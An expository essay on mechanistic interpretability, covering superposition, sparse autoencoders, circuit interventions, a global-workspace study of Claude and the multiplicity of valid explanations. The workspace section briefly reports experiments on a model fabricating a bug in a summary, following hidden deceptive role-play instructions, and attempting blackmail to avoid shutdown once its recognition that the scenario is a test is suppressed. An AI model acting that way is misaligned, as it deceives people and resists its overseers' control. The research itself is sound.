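A neural network processes its input in a series of layers. Each layer contains units that multiply the numbers they receive by weights, add up the results and pass on a new number. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same. The numbers that the units pass on change with every input, and researchers call them activations, after the activity of nerve cells. We can draw the activations of two units as an arrow on paper. The activations of ten thousand units form an arrow in 10,000 dimensions, which nobody can draw, but we can calculate lengths and angles in the same way.

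A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as being about Texas. The word comes from older work on pattern recognition, in which programmers chose the properties that a program would measure. A programmer might have a spam filter count exclamation marks, for example. Modern networks form their own features during training. Researchers at first looked for a single unit for each feature, and some units in image networks do seem to respond to red or to vertical edges. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recounts how this simple matching became doubtful as networks grew. Many researchers now think that a feature usually corresponds to a direction across many units, so that the network represents Texas when its activations extend far along the "Texas" direction.

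Williams and colleagues point out that people use "feature" for both a property and the thing inside the network that represents it. It is clearer to call the property the feature and the thing inside the network its direction.

A circuit is a set of features or components, together with the connections between them, that carries out one task. Neuroscientists took the word from electrical engineering, and neural network researchers took it from neuroscience. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI described a circuit for recognising cars in an image network. Units that respond to windows excite the car unit when the windows are near the top of the image patch and inhibit it when they are near the bottom. Units that respond to wheels do the opposite.

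No published author seems to have sorted these words into Hesse's three groups, so the following attempt is a new one:

| | Circuit | Feature |
|---|---|---|
| Source | an electrical circuit | a programmer's list of measurements |
| Positive analogy | signals pass between connected parts, and removing a part can change the output | each has a strength that varies with the input and affects the output |
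| Negative analogy | electric current is conserved and flows in a closed loop, but activations are not conserved and run from input to output | a programmer chooses each measurement and stores it in its own place |
| Neutral analogy | whether a part does the same job wherever it appears | whether there is a fixed list, and whether people have words for everything on it |

Researchers can test the neutral analogy. An engineer can move a resistor from one circuit to another and expect it to behave as before. In 2023 Jack Merullo and colleagues tested whether parts of GPT-2 Medium, a small language model, could be reused in a similar way. They compared the circuit for completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the circuit for naming the colour of an object in a list. The two circuits shared about 78 per cent of their attention heads, components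 that carry information from earlier words to later ones. When the researchers adjusted four heads to work as they did in the first circuit, the model's accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent. At least in this case, the parts could be reused as the word "circuit" suggests.

### Five features in two dimensions

When two waves cross, their heights add up, and physicists call this superposition. Interpretability researchers use the same word for the hypothesis that a neural network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap.

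Suppose a layer has two units and has to store five features. Directions at right angles don't interfere with one another, but a flat sheet has room for only two of them. The network can instead space five arrows of length 1 evenly around a circle, so that their tips form a regular pentagon. To read a feature, the next layer measures how far the activations extend along that feature's direction. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the readings are:

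- 1 for feature 1.
- cos 72°, or about 0.31, for its neighbours, features 2 and 5.
- cos 144°, or about −0.81, for features 3 and 4.

The false readings are interference. The next layer can remove them by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and treating negative results as zero. This leaves 0.69 for feature 1, which the layer can scale back to 1, and zero for the others.

The method fails if features 1 and 3 occur together. Their arrows add up to an arrow of length 0.62 in exactly the direction of feature 2. The readings are 0.19 for features 1 and 3 and 0.62 for feature 2, so only feature 2, which was absent, is left after the subtraction.

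The picture therefore predicts that networks will use superposition for features that rarely occur together. If each of the five features is present 20 per cent of the time, independently of the rest, two or more will occur together in 26 per cent of inputs. If each is present 10 per cent of the time, the figure is 8 per cent.

Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, tested the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained tiny networks to squeeze five numbers, each representing a feature, into two dimensions and recover them. When all the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, as a pentagon. Larger toy networks produced triangles,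 tetrahedra and other regular shapes. The researchers compared these shapes with solutions to J. J. Thomson's 1904 problem of how electrons that repel one another would spread out over a sphere.

Interference could also let someone fool a network by changing many features slightly, so that their small overlaps with another feature add up to a large false reading. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks became much easier to fool in this way once the networks used superposition. By Hesse's definition, a prediction is strong if it brings in an observable property the theory did not previously cover. This one was strong because the hypothesis had been about storage, not resistance to attack.

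These networks show that training can produce superposition, but they don't establish that it does so in a large language model, where nobody knows the true features in advance. Superposition is more plausible in large networks than the pentagon's large overlaps suggest. Two random directions in 10,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.01, so a layer of that size has room for far more than 10,000 directions with little overlap between any two.

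### Sparse autoencoders

If large networks do use superposition, researchers need a way to find the directions. An autoencoder is a network trained to encode its input and then reproduce it from that encoding. A sparse autoencoder does this with the activations of another network, rewriting them as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Much of the idea of sparse coding comes from neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that a program trained to describe photographs with as few elements as possible learns elements that resemble the edge detectors in the visual cortex.

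Let h be the activations, d₁, d₂ and so on the directions in the dictionary, and f₁, f₂ and so on the strengths, none of which can be negative. In the basic version, training makes

(the squared distance between h and f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …) + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

as small as possible on average. The first part rewards accuracy and the second rewards using little of the dictionary, with λ setting the balance between them.

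In the pentagon, an arrow of length 1 along the second direction could be 1 × d₂, or it could be 1.62 × d₁ + 1.62 × d₃. Both are exact, but the strengths add up to 1 in the first case and 3.24 in the second, so the autoencoder selects the first. That is wrong if the network was representing features 1 and 3 together, so the method is only as reliable as the assumption that features are sparse.

In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to split a layer of 512 units into more than 4,000 directions, including one for DNA sequences and one for Hebrew text. The following year Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in a much larger model. When researchers held it at ten times its usual maximum, the model began to generate text identifying itself as the bridge. The number of directions depends on the dictionary size the researcher chooses, so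 it is doubtful that there is one correct list.

### Changing the network to test the picture

Researchers often test for a feature by training a second program, a probe, to detect it in the activations. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, explain why this is weak evidence that the network uses the feature. If someone throws block letters into a pond, an observer with a good enough instrument might work out the word from the ripples, but that doesn't mean the pond uses the word. To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers have to change the activations and see how the output changes.

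Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Jack Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) tests a circuit diagram by checking what it predicts. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The model might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin, or it might have worked out first that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The researchers found active directions for Texas and drew a circuit in which these led to the answer. If the circuit is right, replacing the directions for Texas with those for California partway through the computation should make the model name California's capital, even though the question still mentions Dallas. When they made this change, the model answered "Sacramento". Substituting Georgia gave "Atlanta", and substituting the Byzantine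 Empire gave "Constantinople".

A list of the questions a model receives and the answers it gives can't be used to predict what will happen if someone alters its activations. The two-step picture can, so by Hesse's definition the first successful swap was a strong prediction. Atlanta was then a weak one, because the picture already covered swaps. The researchers could also have got "Sacramento" by running the altered network without any picture of it, but that would have been the experiment itself rather than a prediction of its result. Physicists could not write down the complete equations of a gas, whereas the complete equations of a network are stored in a file. A picture of a network is still useful because it lets people work out what to expect without running the network.

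The swap doesn't rule out a direct link between Dallas and Austin alongside the two-step route, and Lindsey and colleagues thought the model used both. They also reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, so they show that some of the model's behaviour fits a circuit diagram, but not that most of it does.

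Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy". Saying that a model only multiplies matrices, or only predicts the next word, does not settle what mechanisms it has. Their warning is compatible with Hesse's view that scientists explain things by redescribing them, because she also required the new description to yield predictions. "The model is thinking about Texas" meets her requirement if researchers can use it to predict what happens when they swap the model's representation of Texas for another.

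### A theory of consciousness as a picture of a language model

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) took a more ambitious picture from psychology. According to global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel and mostly unconsciously. For example, a reader's brain adjusts posture and controls breathing without the reader noticing (Anthropic, *A global workspace in language models*, 2026). In this theory, a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that all the processors can read. Baars took the idea partly from artificial intelligence programs of the 1970s, which posted their partial results on a common "blackboard".

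Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later developed a version of the theory based on neurons whose long fibres connect distant parts of the brain. The theory is meant to explain which information people can report and reason with. Whether it also explains what experience feels like is disputed, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, says that the findings do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

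Gurnee and colleagues looked for a workspace by looking for whatever the model was ready to put into words. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations affects the words the model produces, now or later in the text. They then averaged this effect over a thousand texts. If a push in some direction raises the score of the word "spider" by 0.3 in one text and by 0.1 in another, the average effect is 0.2. In symbols, they calculated the matrix

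J = average of ∂h_final/∂h,

where h stands for the activations at the layer in question and h_final for those at the last layer, at the same word or a later one. Multiplying h by J, and then by the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final activations into words, gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a matrix of effects. It assigns each word a direction, and the J-space consists of the activations that a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can make up. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

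They then tested whether the J-space has five properties that psychologists associate with conscious access. These are examples from Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Property | What the researchers did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Report | had the model think of a sport or another item, and replaced that item in the J-space | the new item reached its top five answers in 88% of trials |
| Deliberate control | told it to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence | "nine" and then "seven" appeared in the J-space |
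| Reasoning | replaced an unspoken step, such as "spider" with "ant" in a question about the legs of the animal that spins webs | the answer changed to match, here from 8 to 6, on 70% of 50 questions |
| Flexible use | made one replacement, such as France with China, in questions about capital, language and continent | the answer matched in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a replacement twice as strong |
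| Selectivity | replaced "Spanish" with "French" in questions about a Spanish passage | the model called the language French, but still continued the passage in Spanish |

The first result is the least surprising. The lens picks out directions by their effect on the model's output, so changing them should change the output, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. The result about reasoning is more informative, because nothing in the method guarantees that the model will use the same directions for steps that don't appear in its output. The researchers checked this by finding the representation of each such step without the lens and dividing it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part made up only 10 to 15 per cent of the representation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of 90 questions. Swapping the outside part changed the answer in 28 per cent, and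 in only 6 per cent when the researchers also stopped the change from spreading back into the J-space.

### Strong predictions and new names

People already knew that language models could answer questions in two steps and name a sport when asked. Calling these abilities "access to a workspace" only redescribes them. In the more interesting cases, the theory gave researchers a reason to expect something they would not otherwise have looked for.

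Selectivity is one of these. The theory says that routine processing in the brain bypasses the workspace, so swapping a word in the J-space should affect deliberate tasks and leave routine ones alone. Besides the Spanish passages, the researchers used texts with lines of a fixed width. To break a line in the right place, the model has to keep track of how many characters the line contains. The researchers replaced counts in the forties with counts in the sixties in the J-space. The model then gave "65" as the length of a 46-character line, but still broke the lines in the right places when it continued the text. An ordinary list of the model's answers doesn't show that it can get the length wrong and still get the line break right.

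This prediction is only as good as the distinction between deliberate and routine tasks. Gurnee and colleagues admit that it isn't always obvious beforehand which tasks need the J-space, and suggest that "automatic" could be defined, for language models, as not needing the J-space. Under that definition, selectivity would be true whatever the experiments showed, so it could no longer count as a successful prediction.

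Dehaene and Naccache (2026) suggested further tests in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* while the study was still under way. In the brain, information enters the workspace by "ignition". The response to a faint image either dies away or becomes a sudden, widespread burst of activity after about a quarter of a second, with few intermediate responses. They proposed giving the model evidence of varying strength and checking whether the J-space switches on as abruptly.

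Gurnee and colleagues ran a version of this test. They mixed the numerical codes for two countries in different proportions and put the mixture into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", using 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. In the early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the proportions. From a little more than a third of the way through the model, they shifted abruptly towards one country or the other. Even an equal mixture usually became one of the two, depending on the sentence.

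This was a strong prediction because the workspace picture had not previously covered how the model handles ambiguous input. But the activations as a whole switched abruptly in this way, with the part in the J-space switching slightly sooner. Other researchers, whom Gurnee and colleagues cite, had already found similarly sharp boundaries in the middle layers without assuming a workspace. Ignition therefore supports the picture, but less than it would if only a workspace could produce it.

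Another test is based on a conditioning experiment in which people learn that a tone precedes a puff of air to the eye. If the tone and the puff overlap, people can learn the connection without being aware of it, but if a second or two separates them, they have to be aware of it. To test Claude in a similar way, the researchers made up sequences in which the first word determines the last, so that "violin" always leads to "river", and varied the number of words in between. Dehaene and Naccache report preliminary results in which removing the J-space made the model worse at the task when the gap was long but made no difference when the two words were adjacent.

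The other test used a passage about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and asked the model to name either the country or a different one. Removing "France" from the earlier layers of the J-space hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but when asked for a different country, it named France about five times as often as before. Both experiments tested abilities that nobody had used to define the J-space, and the idea of testing them came from the theory about brains.

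Gurnee and colleagues call the idea behind a new training method a "strong prediction". If a model reasons with the same representations it uses for speech, changing what it would say when interrupted should change how it behaves when uninterrupted. They stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through ten thousand tasks, asked it to reflect on what it was doing, and trained it only on reflections that appealed to ethical principles. They then tested it without asking it to reflect. In one test, the model had to summarise work in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and made one up. On a scale from 0 for admitting this to 1 for presenting the bug as real, its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after the training. Removing 176 words related to ethics and reflection from the J-space brought the score back to 0.22.

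This is a strong prediction in Hesse's sense too, because it connects the picture with the effects of training. The first half of the result is not much evidence for a workspace, since practice in writing about honesty might make a model more honest in many ways that don't involve one. The removal experiment is better evidence, because it traces most of the improvement to the J-space. In a second test, which used role-play with hidden deceptive instructions, training lowered the average deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing the words raised it only to 0.23. This result is harder to interpret, because the removal also made the untrained model more deceptive.

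The researchers have named some of their most striking findings but not yet explained them. When they told the model not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while it copied a sentence, both "bridge" and "damn" appeared in the J-space. Across 40 such topics, "damn" appeared in 82 per cent of trials. The researchers tentatively call this a trace of the model monitoring its own thoughts, but they have not shown that failing to suppress the thought causes "damn" to appear. The instruction alone might cause it.

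The researchers went further with the words "fake" and "fictional", which appeared when the model read a staged story in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. When they removed these and similar words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 trials, up from 0. It is therefore reasonable to say that the model recognised the story as a test and that this affected what it did. The claim that "the model is annoyed with itself" remains a guess.

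### Where the workspace picture breaks down

The negative analogy is large. Information in the brain's workspace circulates in loops, which can sustain a thought for as long as necessary. A language model of this type passes information through its layers once for each word, and can continue a line of thought only by writing words and reading them back. According to workspace theory, the brain also has special neurons for the workspace, while the J-space consists of directions across the same units the model uses for everything else. Dehaene and Naccache add that the model has no body and forms no lasting memory of a conversation, because the conversation does not change its connections.

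These differences matter more for some conclusions than for others. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a stack of layers can do the same thing as a loop that runs a limited number of times. If so, the lack of loops doesn't count against using the picture for short pieces of reasoning. But it is a strong reason not to expect anything like the brain's spontaneous activity at rest, because nothing happens in the model until someone gives it an input.

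The J-space's capacity first seemed different from that of human working memory, but the comparison has become less clear. The J-space holds about 25 active words at a time, while most estimates put human working memory at three or four items. However, many of the 25 words are facets of one idea. When the researchers gave the model lists of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of them at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. But the model can also access any earlier word in the text without having kept it in the J-space, which people cannot do.

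Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long make the most detailed criticism in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited. They separate three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- Some representations in the model are available for report and flexible reasoning.
- These representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects.
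- The stream is a global workspace, which connects specialised modules and sends the same information to all of them.

Butlin and colleagues think the evidence is strong for the first claim and suggestive but inconclusive for the second. The representations might be useful for different reasons and have little in common except that each makes some word more likely. Gurnee and colleagues found that later parts of the network amplify J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, and took this as a sign of broadcasting. Butlin and colleagues reply that the lens selects directions for their effect on the output, so it should find influential ones whether or not there is a workspace. On the third claim, Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence of separate modules.

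According to the introduction to the external commentary, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated some of the experiments on a model whose weights are public. This makes the findings less likely to be peculiar to Claude, but it does not show whether the J-space is a collection of useful representations or a single stream. To determine that, researchers would need to know how information enters the J-space. If one mechanism selected what enters, based partly on what was already there, the word "workspace" would describe more than a list of similar effects. Gurnee and colleagues have seen the contents change with the task, but have not found the mechanism that changes them.

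## When several pictures of the same neural network fit

Researchers who swap "Texas" for "California" inside a neural network can show that their picture predicts the effect of the change, but this doesn't rule out other pictures that predict the same effect. Hertz expected several pictures to fit the same facts and left the choice among them partly to convenience. Physicists studying a gas or an atom could compare only the few pictures someone had thought of, but researchers studying a small enough neural network can list and test every candidate of a certain kind.

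### Thousands of readings of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network that computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two layers of three units between its inputs and its output. The researchers ran every possible circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects inputs to output, as if it were a whole network, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to describe each circuit as a set of logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of about 536 per circuit.

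A made-up example shows how one unit can count as several different gates. Let the inputs be x and y, and suppose the first layer has two units:

| x | y | Unit 1 (x + 2y) | Unit 2 (2x + y) | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Later layers can compute XOR from these values. To read a unit as a gate, someone has to choose a cut-off and treat every value above it as 1. Unit 1 is an OR gate if the cut-off is between 0 and 1, a copy of y if it is between 1 and 2, and an AND gate if it is between 2 and 3. Unit 2 can likewise be OR, a copy of x, or AND, so there are nine ways to read the two units together.

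Méloux and colleagues accepted only consistent descriptions, in which the readings of earlier units always determine those of later ones. Six of the nine pairs fail this test. If both units are OR gates, for example, the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) give the same readings but need different outputs. The three pairs that pass are OR and AND, AND and OR, and copies of the two inputs.

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm for XOR and choosing units that might carry out its intermediate steps. They swapped the values of those units between inputs to see whether the output changed as the algorithm required. They tried only two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total.

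Larger networks allowed even more descriptions. When the researchers widened the two layers from two units to five, the median number of gate descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several rules at once reduced the number, but only up to four rules. In a network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

They acknowledge that toy networks differ greatly from language models, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale should show why. The figure of 85 is also generous, because it includes circuits that would work equally well with a part removed.

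*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for language models. The study looked for the smallest set of attention heads that is enough to complete sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. It searched GPT-2 small and five models of the same design that differed from one another only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. Each model has 144 heads and therefore 10,296 possible pairs. In each of the five models, exactly one pair was enough, while GPT-2 small needed three heads. Looking for the smallest circuit can therefore single one out, though the result depends on where researchers set the threshold for "enough".

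The same work covers 30 small networks that keep track of whether they have received an odd or even number of 1s. All were perfectly accurate, but the smallest circuit had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. These differences don't count against pictures of networks, because accurate pictures of different circuits should differ, just as drawings of two clocks should differ if the clocks keep the same time with different gears. The problem arises when several different pictures fit the same network.

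### Dictionaries that change with the seed

Sparse autoencoders are supposed to find the directions that a network uses for its features. If a network has one fixed list of features, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find roughly the same list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired each direction from one autoencoder with a direction from the other to maximize the average similarity. They counted a direction as shared if it was within about 46 degrees of its partner, both in the weights that detect the feature and in those that rebuild the activations.

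In Pythia 160M, a small language model, the two dictionaries shared 42 per cent of their directions. In Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 directions shared only 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine dictionaries for the smaller model, about 35 per cent of the directions in each appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared directions were easy to describe, which is a reason not to dismiss them as noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other dictionary responded to short groups of letters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

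The amount of overlap depends on the method. An older type of autoencoder, which penalises the total strength of the active directions, produced more similar dictionaries than a newer type that fixes how many directions can be active. Earlier studies of GPT-2 used the older type with smaller dictionaries and found that more than 90 per cent of directions were shared. Longer training also increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it.

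Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, revise the result further. They estimated how likely each direction is to reappear when someone trains a new autoencoder. The stable directions accounted for most of the autoencoder's success in rebuilding the activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. A figure such as 30 per cent therefore overstates the disagreement, because it gives directions that hardly matter the same weight as those that do.

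Gerasimov and colleagues also found that different runs find the same small region of the activations but divide it up differently, so the unstable directions are not just noise. For example, the region might be a flat plane, which one autoencoder describes with axes pointing east and north and another with both axes turned 30 degrees anticlockwise. A point at a distance of 1, in a direction 60 degrees north of east, has the coordinates (0.50, 0.87) on the first pair of axes and (0.87, 0.50) on the second, although the plane and the point's position in it are the same.

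### High scores on networks that have learned nothing

A direction can be easy to describe without reflecting anything the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random numbers in place of the trained weights. They had a language model describe each sampled direction from examples, then tested whether the model could use the description to tell where in a text the direction was active.

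In the larger models, descriptions from trained and random networks scored about equally well. The gap was wider in the smallest models. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave each word a new random code every time it occurred.

Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers may preserve patterns already present in the text. A rare word such as "serendipitous" sends much the same signal into a network wherever it occurs, so an autoencoder can find a direction for it even if the network has learned nothing. But when they counted how many different words activated each direction, they found that directions in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words, while those in random networks still responded to only one or a few. They argue that a high average score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found anything of interest in a trained model, though they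 don't claim that autoencoders find nothing.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation. Yet three types recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the known directions, and the best recovered 43 per cent. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong directions. When all the directions were equally common, the best type recovered 99.9 per cent, so the method can work under the right conditions.

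They then turned to real activations and compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose directions had to stay close to their random starting points. On scales where 1 is perfect, the results were:

| Test | Ordinary | Kept near random start |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Describing the directions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one direction | 0.72 | 0.69 |
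| Changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restriction in the second column, which required each direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point r, is looser than it sounds. In a space of more than 2,000 dimensions, r is almost at right angles to any given feature t. The direction 0.8r + 0.6t is therefore allowed, and its cosine with t is about 0.6, which means these autoencoders could still learn a good deal. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the score for rebuilding fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts to about 0.6. Training the directions adds something, but much less than one might infer from the raw scores. They present their results as a criticism of the tests, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

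The teams that made the image of the black hole M87* took a similar precaution by running their programs on objects of other shapes.

### Mappings that do the work themselves

A test that swaps activations looks harder to pass by accident. Suppose researchers think a network follows a certain algorithm. They need a reversible function, called a mapping, that rearranges a layer's activations so that each variable in the algorithm has its own place. They run the network on two inputs, replace the contents of one place in the first run with those from the second, reverse the mapping, and let the first run finish. The swap succeeds if the output changes as it would in the algorithm.

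Most researchers use only linear mappings, which here amount to choosing new axes. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this limit, if an algorithm and a network solve the same task, some mapping between them makes every swap succeed. The proof also assumes that the inputs are countable, that the network has enough units in the right order for the algorithm's steps, that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output.

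The last two assumptions allow the mapping, in effect, to carry out the algorithm itself. It can recover the network's exact input from the activations, then replace those activations with ones that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires.

A single unit illustrates the difference between simple and flexible mappings. Suppose its values on four sentences are 0.13, 0.21, 0.58 and 0.90, and the algorithm has a variable that is 1 for the first and last sentences and 0 for the other two. No single cut-off on the unit's value reproduces this variable, but a look-up table can do so for any four different values, regardless of what the network does with them.

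Sutter and colleagues tested this on a task in which the model must decide who receives something in a story about two people. Their algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the names come in the order A, B, A, B or A, B, B, A. With flexible mappings, every swap succeeded even in Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it applies only to networks that solve the task. In a model with 410 million parameters, a flexible mapping worked almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Linear mappings came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

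The theorem guarantees that a suitable mapping exists, but not that anyone can find it from a limited number of examples. When Sutter and colleagues tested their mappings on names that had not appeared in the training sentences, the mappings failed, which suggests that the mappings had memorised facts about particular names. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear mappings when there is reason to think the feature is linear, but see no principled way to balance simplicity against accuracy when there isn't.

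*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for the linear limit. It reports that no one has yet found a pretrained large language model that uses a non-linear representation of a variable to produce its output. But small networks trained to repeat sequences do have such representations, and researchers who search only with linear mappings are unlikely to find any in larger models.

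### Whether the parts are useful

We can test whether features are useful without settling whether they are real. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting from a model's activations whether a text has some property. They compared them with ordinary probes on 113 datasets, under difficult conditions such as few examples or wrong labels. The autoencoders sometimes did better on a particular dataset, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement.

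In March 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported a similarly disappointing result. Simple probes detected harmful intent in users' requests better than probes that used a sparse autoencoder, especially on kinds of request not in the training data. The team announced that it would give research on sparse autoencoders lower priority.

Defenders can fairly reply that both tasks favour ordinary probes. To train a probe, researchers need to know what they are looking for and have labelled examples of it. An autoencoder might help them notice something nobody had thought of, and the DeepMind team also thought it could be useful for exploration. To support this reply, researchers would need to show that autoencoders lead to discoveries that simpler methods would have missed and that they can confirm by other means.

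Usefulness is also an imperfect guide to truth. Ptolemy's circles were useful but not real, and a correct description of a network might not help detect harmful requests. The poor results are strongest as evidence against the claim that dictionary directions are the natural units for all work on a network's concepts.

### Proposed criteria

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the kind of explanation that the field should seek. It should meet four conditions:

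- It is *model-level*, so it explains the network itself, not a larger system of software around it.
- It is *ontic*, meaning that it refers to things that are really there and not just to convenient fictions.
- It is *causal-mechanistic*, so it traces the steps from cause to effect without gaps.
- It is *falsifiable*, so some possible result would count against it.

These conditions exclude explanations that only describe correlations. But we can't use them to choose among the readings of the XOR network, because each reading refers to real units, describes a sequence of causes and makes testable claims.

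Ayonrinde and Jaburi's idea of "explanatory faithfulness" is more helpful. An explanation is faithful if the values it gives for each layer closely match the network's actual activations. In the made-up example, unit 1 takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. If it is an OR gate, the best single guess for its value when the gate reads 1 is 2, the average of 1, 2 and 3. The average squared error over the four inputs is then

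(0 + 1 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.5.

If it is a copy of y, the best guesses are 0.5 and 2.5, and the error falls to 0.25. If it is an AND gate, the error is 0.5 again. The same holds for unit 2, so the reading in which the units copy the inputs is better by this criterion.

But the description "x + 2y" has no error, because it repeats what the unit does. Taken to the limit, the criterion would favour a complete copy of the network, which nobody could understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that people have to choose how precise an explanation should be, depending on what they want it for. They also argue that a network has one ideal explanation in terms of its own internal structure. Even if they are right, researchers still need a way to test whether they have found it.

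In a companion paper, also from 2025, they collect virtues that philosophers of science have looked for in explanations, including accuracy, simplicity, wide scope and fruitfulness. One comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who thinks a good explanation is hard to vary without spoiling it. The XOR readings do badly by this standard, since moving a cut-off turns one gate into another. Simplicity is less decisive, because Méloux and colleagues found that preferring circuits with fewer parts still left more than one explanation. They also doubt that one extra unit is a good enough reason to reject a quite different account.

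The main criteria deal with different failures:

| Criterion | Failures it would exclude | Failures that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Match the activations at each layer | gate readings that fit only roughly | descriptions that fit equally well, such as turned axes |
| Do clearly better than a random control | high scores that untrained networks also reach | many circuits in one trained network, and dictionaries that change with the seed |
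| Use a simple mapping and test it on new inputs | mappings that memorise the inputs | different linear descriptions of the same activations |
| Beat simple methods on a practical task | dictionaries that add nothing to ordinary probes | false descriptions that happen to be useful |

### Conventional units and wrong ones

Descriptions that fit the same network can conflict in different ways, so the fact that several fit doesn't show that all of them are arbitrary. If two autoencoders divide the same plane with different axes, anyone can translate one description into the other, and both give the same prediction for any change to a point in the plane. The choice of axes is a convention. Similarly, moving the zero meridian from Greenwich to Paris changes every longitude by about 2.3 degrees but doesn't change the distances between cities. The plane can therefore be a real feature of the network's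 activations even though its axes are not.

The readings of the XOR units are not conventional in this sense, because they make different predictions. Suppose we set unit 1 to its value for the inputs (0, 1) and leave unit 2 at its value for (1, 0). If the units are OR and AND gates, their values are 1 and 0, so the output should be 1. If they copy the inputs, both values are 1, so the output should be 0. This one experiment can show that at least one of the readings is wrong.

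Sometimes two descriptions are both right because the network does the same job in two ways. The model that answered "Austin", for example, seemed to use both a two-step route and a direct link, and either might be enough without the other. Researchers can test whether this explains some of a network's working circuits by disabling one circuit and checking whether the whole network relies on it.

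Random controls raise a different problem. If an untrained network would score almost as well, a high score barely changes the probability that the picture is right, though this doesn't show that the picture is false.

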